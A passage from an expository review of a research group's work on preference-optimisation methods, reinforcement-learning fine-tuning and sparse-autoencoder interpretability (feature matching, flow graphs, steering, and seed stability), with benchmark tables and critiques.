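To make the comparison fair, Gorbatovski and colleagues gave every method a separate supervised stage first and added a β parameter to ORPO and ASFT, which lacked one. Both changes raised scores, and much of the two methods' apparent weakness had come from how people trained them. On AlpacaEval 2, the separate stage raised ORPO from 14.8 to 24.1, about level with DPO's 23.4, and ASFT from 14.5 to 16.4. In another set-up, tuning β added a further 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT.

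They then tuned all eight methods, usually trying at least six values of β and several learning rates for each. The whole project used about 651 GPU-days, or nearly two years of computing on a single processor. The table gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score and the Arena-Hard score for Llama 3.1 8B, and the average score on six sets of mathematics problems for Qwen 2.5 14B:

| Method | Type | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Mathematics |
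|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 26.82 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 28.18 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 27.65 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 28.25 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 23.15 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | pointwise | 23.21 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 23.19 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 20.82 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

Every pairwise method beats every pointwise one in all three columns. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, so a complete separation like this on any one measure would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time. The differences within the pairwise group are small, and the order changes from one test to the next. The mathematics results are useful because the answers are either right or wrong and can be scored without GPT-4 as a judge.

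The most direct evidence comes from experiments that kept the score the same and changed only how it entered the loss. With a score from AlphaPO, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 31.6 on mathematics using the pairwise version and 29.2 using the pointwise version. With a score from a variant of DPO, the figures were 28.4 and 27.5. With a model half the size, the gaps shrank to 0.2 and 0.3 points.

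The advantage also disappeared on Reddit summaries, where seven of the eight methods won more than 90% of comparisons and ASFT won 87.2%. It disappeared again on general questions with a 3-billion-parameter Llama, where all eight scored between 10.3 and 11.4 on AlpacaEval. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the choice of method matters mainly when a task is moderately difficult for the model.

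Their explanation starts from the fact that some prompts get high scores for almost any answer. Adding the same amount to both answers' scores leaves a pairwise loss unchanged, because the amount cancels in the subtraction. It does change a pointwise loss, so training uses some of the model's capacity to shift scores up or down without improving their order. Both kinds of method do about equally well on easy tasks, where the model has capacity to spare, and on very hard ones, where it has too little to correct these shifts.

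An early test with very small networks fits this account. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, pairwise training reached 44% accuracy and pointwise training 42% with a single hidden unit, but with three units they reached 89% and 71%. Results from networks this small can only suggest how language models behave, and the researchers say it remains unclear whether removing such biases is ever useful in itself. Their conclusions apply only to training on fixed sets of answer pairs, not to training in which the model keeps producing new answers for people or software to compare.

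### What the comparison means for the group's own method

The eight methods did not include KTO or any Trust Region version, so the comparison tests the group's own proposal only indirectly. With thorough tuning, plain DPO scored 26.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and plain IPO scored 28.2. The Trust Region paper had reported 18.2 for DPO and 14.4 for IPO, and 27.7 and 29.5 for its own versions.

The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. The later experiments used Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 3, and the model scored 10.3 before preference training, compared with 8.5 in the earlier work. But both papers used the same two training datasets, and a starting difference of under two points seems too small to explain a rise of nearly 14 points in plain IPO. Most of the reported advantage on this benchmark probably comes from weak baselines. SimPO and ORPO, which use no reference policy, also did as well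 as DPO, so the handling of the reference is less likely to be decisive.

The main evidence for updating the reference model now comes from the Pythia experiments, in which the group ran the plain methods itself and varied β. Settling the question would require tuning the plain and Trust Region methods equally on the same model, preferably on problems with checkable answers.

### From preference pairs to rewards

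Several of the group's 2025 papers use reinforcement learning. Unlike DPO, which trains a model on answers collected in advance, reinforcement learning rewards answers that the model writes during training. It suits tasks such as mathematics, where software can check the result.

ESSA trains models with evolutionary search instead of gradients, the slopes normally used to decide how to change each weight. Evolutionary search scores many variations of a model and moves towards the better ones. It needs only the scores, so it avoids the memory-intensive step of working backwards through the network.

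*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (EMNLP 2025) still uses gradients but trains very little of the model. It leaves the original weights unchanged and uses rewards to learn steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to the model's hidden states. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, one vector per layer comes to about 131,000 trained numbers, or 0.0016% of the total. Steering with sparse autoencoders, by contrast, uses features that the autoencoder has already found. Vectors this small are also easier to study than changes spread across billions of weights, and the follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, makes use of this.

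## Tracing features inside language models, 2024–2026

Since 2024 the group has also worked on interpretability, the study of what a model's hidden states represent. In its two main papers on the subject, the group traces features from one layer to the next using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Later research has shown that the features an SAE finds depend partly on how researchers train it, so some of the group's results need qualifying.

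### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons, the individual numbers in a hidden state, often respond to several unrelated things, so looking at one neuron is often not enough to find a concept. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has many more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so each concept gets a direction, a pattern spread over many neurons, and the patterns overlap. At the word "Paris", for example, the hidden state might be a sum of directions for cities, for France and for capitalised words.

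An SAE tries to recover these directions. For a hidden state x it computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The first equation, the encoder, gives each feature in the dictionary a number called its activation. The function σ sets most activations to zero. The second equation, the decoder, multiplies each feature's vector, a column of W_dec, by the feature's activation and adds up the results to get x̂. Training brings x̂ close to x while keeping the number of active features small. In Gemma 2 2B, the small Google model used in most of the group's tests, the hidden state has 2,304 numbers. The usual dictionary for this model has about 16,000 features, of which about 70 or 80 are active at a time.

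The Gemma SAEs use a form of σ called JumpReLU, which leaves a feature's value unchanged if it is above that feature's threshold θ and otherwise sets it to zero. TopK, a common alternative, keeps the k largest values. The standard measure of quality is explained variance, the share of the variation in x that x̂ reproduces.

To find out what a feature means, researchers show a language model the texts that activate the feature and ask for a description. The website Neuronpedia publishes such descriptions for the Gemma SAEs.

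### Matching features between layers

Each layer has its own sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose features are in arbitrary order. Feature 500 might concern weddings at layer 12 and computer code at layer 13. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) proposed SAE Match, a method for pairing up features from two layers that needs only the weights of their SAEs and no text.

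It looks for the one-to-one pairing π that minimises

Σᵢ ‖dᵢ − d′_π(i)‖²,

where dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i in one layer and d′ stands for the vectors in the other. This is an assignment problem, like giving each worker one job at the lowest total cost. Suppose features A and B have to be paired with C and D, and the squared distances are 0.1 for A–C, 0.3 for A–D, 0.2 for B–C and 0.9 for B–D. Pairing A with its nearest neighbour, C, leaves B with D, for a total of 1.0. The best assignment is A–D and B–C, with a total of 0.5, even though it separates A from the feature most like it. The full method also compares encoder weights, but decoder vectors alone worked about as well.

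Hidden states get larger as they pass through the model, and the thresholds grow with them. The decoder vectors all have similar lengths, so they don't reflect this growth. Balagansky and colleagues therefore fold each feature's threshold, θ, into its weights. They divide the feature's encoder weights and bias by θ, multiply its decoder vector by θ, and set the new threshold to 1.

For example, a feature with threshold θ = 4 and decoder vector (0.6, 0.8) adds 12 × (0.6, 0.8) = (7.2, 9.6) to the output when its encoder value is 12. Folding divides the encoder value and the threshold by 4, giving 3 and 1, and multiplies the decoder vector by 4, giving (2.4, 3.2). The feature still adds 3 × (2.4, 3.2) = (7.2, 9.6). An encoder value of 2 becomes 0.5, which is also below the threshold, so the feature adds nothing before or after folding. The output stays the same, but the decoder vector is four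 times as long, so the distance between two features reflects their typical scale as well as their direction.

To test the matches, the researchers followed 100 features through 16 layers of Gemma 2. GPT-4o mini compared the Neuronpedia descriptions of matched features and labelled each pair as having the same meaning, possibly the same, or different, for a total of about 1,600 judgments. Folding improved the results. The paper also reports that folded matching gives smaller distances between folded weights, but this is weak evidence because folded matching minimises those distances.

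Before layer 10, almost no pairs had the same meaning. The researchers mainly attribute this to large differences between the early SAEs in how many features are active at once. The averages vary widely at first, from 141 at layer 2 to 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4, and choosing SAEs with more similar averages improved the explained variance. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the averages at layers 5 to 9 are all between 68 and 73, about as steady as in the later layers where matching works. The researchers also suggest that early features mix several meanings and are hard to describe, which fits the finding that matched features in early layers tended to be active together even when their descriptions differed.

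From layer 10 on, a feature stayed recognisable for about five layers. The researchers also tried skipping a layer by replacing the features active before it with their matches and decoding the result as the next hidden state. Past layer 10, this did little damage. But encoding and decoding the old hidden state without any matching did about as well there, so the test mainly confirms that neighbouring late layers are similar.

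### Flow graphs

SAE Match can link a feature to its counterpart in the previous layer, but it doesn't show what happened in between. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the hidden state. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (ICML 2025), Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues used SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the hidden state to work out where a feature comes from.

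They replaced the assignment problem with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each feature in a layer's output, they find the most similar decoder vector in the previous layer's output, the attention output and the MLP output. Several features can share a match, so A and B in the example above could both go to C. There are four possible results:

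| Best match in previous layer | Best match in attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Close | Distant | Carried over unchanged |
| Close | Close | Existed already, then processed in this layer |
| Distant | Close | New in this layer |
| Distant | Distant | Unclear |

Repeating this backwards through the layers produces a flow graph of the feature's history. One graph starts from a particle physics feature at layer 24. In the first six layers, its predecessors concern experiments and physics in general. At layer 7, the best match in the MLP output is a feature about datasets and measurements (similarity 0.82), while the best match in the previous layer is a feature about dark matter (only 0.3). In later layers, the features shift towards theory and the Standard Model. The researchers class the layer 7 feature as processed, but its similarity to the previous layer is so low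 that it could just as well count as new. The labels depend on cut-offs that differ by layer.

Other researchers had found that strongly amplifying a feature for London made Gemma write about fashion and exhibitions. Another flow graph may explain this odd result, since the feature's predecessors in the first half of the model concern fashion.

Laptev and colleagues also ran a deactivation test, because similar vectors don't prove that one feature causes another. They subtracted a predecessor's contribution from the hidden state and checked whether the later feature switched off. The test covered 13,106 active features at layers 6, 12 and 18. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing one picked at random from the five closest, which is good evidence that the links are partly causal. But in most cases the feature switched off only when they removed all its matched predecessors,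 and it often stayed active even then, so the graphs evidently miss some causes. When the researchers grouped features by which predecessors were active, the largest group had no active predecessors.

The same paper's comparison of layers 14 and 15 casts some doubt on *Mechanistic Permutability*. Cosine matching predicted the next hidden state better than one-to-one matching. Folding barely changed which pairs the one-to-one method found, although it did help convert activations to the right scale. The comparison covered only one pair of layers, but it suggests that folding matters less for finding matches than the earlier paper proposed.

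### Steering across several layers

Steering with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) means adding a feature's decoder vector to the hidden state to promote a topic, or subtracting it to suppress one. A single large change can push the hidden state far from anything the model normally produces. Flow graphs identify related features in many layers, so many small changes can be made instead.

To test suppression, Laptev and colleagues chose ten physics features and used flow graphs to find related ones. Gemma 2 2B then continued a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics, and GPT-4o mini rated the text from 0 to 5 for coherence and for the presence of scientific concepts. The combined score was (1 − topic) × coherence, so incoherent text scored low even if it avoided physics. Intervening in all layers up to a chosen one worked better than intervening in that layer alone, and both worked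 better than using only the original ten features. The results also depended less on the strength of the intervention. These gains are shown in charts without exact figures, and they come from one topic and one prompt.

Promoting topics worked less well. Starting from layer 12 features for anger, mental health, weddings and religion, the researchers added related features in several layers, usually more weakly in later ones. The topics became more prominent, but the text often became less coherent. Amplifying the religion feature, for instance, pushed the output towards biblical language.

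In their impact statement, the researchers say that better control could help developers steer models away from harmful or biased outputs. They also warn that people could use similar techniques to bypass safeguards, and argue for continuing the research and discussing it openly rather than stopping it. Both effects are plausible, but the experiments didn't test harmful outputs or safeguards.

### Three ways to build better SAEs

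In 2025 the group also published three methods for training SAEs. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, an EMNLP paper, dealt with the need to train a new SAE for every number of active features. Their method, HierarchicalTopK, minimises the average error over all the numbers up to a maximum K:

L = (1/K) Σⱼ ‖x − x̂ⱼ‖²,

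where x̂ⱼ uses only the j most active features. The program adds features one at a time and records the error as it goes, so a training step takes only 1.3% longer than with an equally optimised TopK. On Gemma 2 2B, one SAE with K = 128 matched or beat SAEs trained separately for 32, 64 and 128 features.

The encoder requires a lot of computation because it calculates a separate value for every feature in the dictionary. In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) reduced this computation by using correlations between features. Their KronSAE calculates a smaller set of values and combines them in pairs. A feature is active only if both its values, u and v, are positive, and its activation is then √(uv). Four values of one kind and four of another give 16 features from eight calculations. In one case,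 one value responded to the suffix "-like", regions and spirituality, and the other to directions and places. Together they gave a feature for geographical directions. The method cut the encoder's computation by more than 40% and lost less than 1% of explained variance.

SAEs trained mostly on English web pages handle other material badly. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAE Boost, which leaves the old SAE unchanged and trains a small second one on its errors, x − x̂, using texts from the new domain. Adding the two outputs raised explained variance on Russian texts from 0.455 to 0.725 for a Qwen model, with a change of less than 1% on general text. However, a second SAE trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could lower explained variance on general text by up to 31%. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), by other researchers,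 had appeared two months earlier and also trained SAEs on each other's errors, in order to combine general-purpose SAEs.

### Do features depend on the random seed?

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which SAE training starts. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same model and data but with different seeds learn substantially different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the papers that introduced the technique, had hinted at this. It reported a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no point that stood out as the correct way to break up a hidden state.

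If another seed gives different features, a flow graph may describe the history of one SAE's dictionary more than that of a concept in the model.

The group replied in June 2026. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. They counted a feature as found again if another SAE had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Stable features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable ones in at most 5%. Results varied by type of SAE:

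| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Original design (ReLU) | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |

Removing the unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Taken together, though, they covered much the same region of the hidden state in every run. Different sets of features can describe the same region equally well, and an artificial test showed how this could happen with SAEs. When the researchers confined 20 known features to a plane, each reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while 80 features spread over all dimensions reappeared almost every time.

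This reply supports much of the work on matching. In GPT-2, features with a match in the next layer were mostly stable, and the JumpReLU type used in both Gemma papers had few unstable features. But with JumpReLU, about a third of features were neither stable nor unstable, so any single flow graph may still contain links that would change with another seed. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that overlapping axes may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

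Training SAEs on more data makes their features more stable, up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although the smaller amounts were often enough for good reconstruction. In the group's own tests on GPT-2, about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

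The three training methods' savings in computation and gains in explained variance are unaffected, since neither depends on finding the same features twice. The claims about interpretability are weaker. All three papers support them with automatic scores, which test whether a language model's description of a feature predicts where it will be active. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights can also score highly, even though that model has learned nothing. Few of these SAEs' features were stable across seeds, so comparing several seeds reveals a failure that the scores miss.

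### How many features should be active?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Sparse but Wrong* (ICML 2026) that there is a right number of active features for an SAE, and that an SAE with too few learns the wrong features. Researchers have usually treated the number as a choice, trading better reconstruction for simpler explanations as they reduce it.

They built artificial data from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE that was allowed 11 active features recovered all 50. With a limit of five, the SAE mixed correlated features together, because a blend of two features that often occur together captures more than either does alone. Its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE given the correct features and the same limit. Training therefore favours the mixed features, and so does the usual practice of ranking SAEs by reconstruction error at a given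 number of active features.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so evidence from real models is less direct. For Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the best average is around 200 active features per token, which is also where individual features were most useful for recognising known concepts. *Mechanistic Permutability* used SAEs with averages between 59 and 141, and in its own tests the matching predicted the next hidden state best at about 70. If 200 is closer to correct, some of the matches may link the same blend of concepts in two layers.

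HierarchicalTopK is more open to this criticism, because it trains on every number of active features from 1 to 128 and the main evidence for it is the kind of ranking that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reject. Its good results across seeds don't rule out blends, since different runs could all learn the same ones. Stability across seeds and avoiding blends also seem to conflict. Among the TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of unstable features rose from 5.3% with 32 active features to 11.8% with 80.

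The suppression result is more robust, because GPT-4o mini judged Gemma's text, and removing a topic can work even if each feature is a blend. Promotion is more vulnerable because amplifying a blend adds several concepts at once, perhaps in combinations that were absent from the model's training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is one reason steering with SAEs often works less well than expected, and it could also explain some of the lost coherence in the group's experiments.
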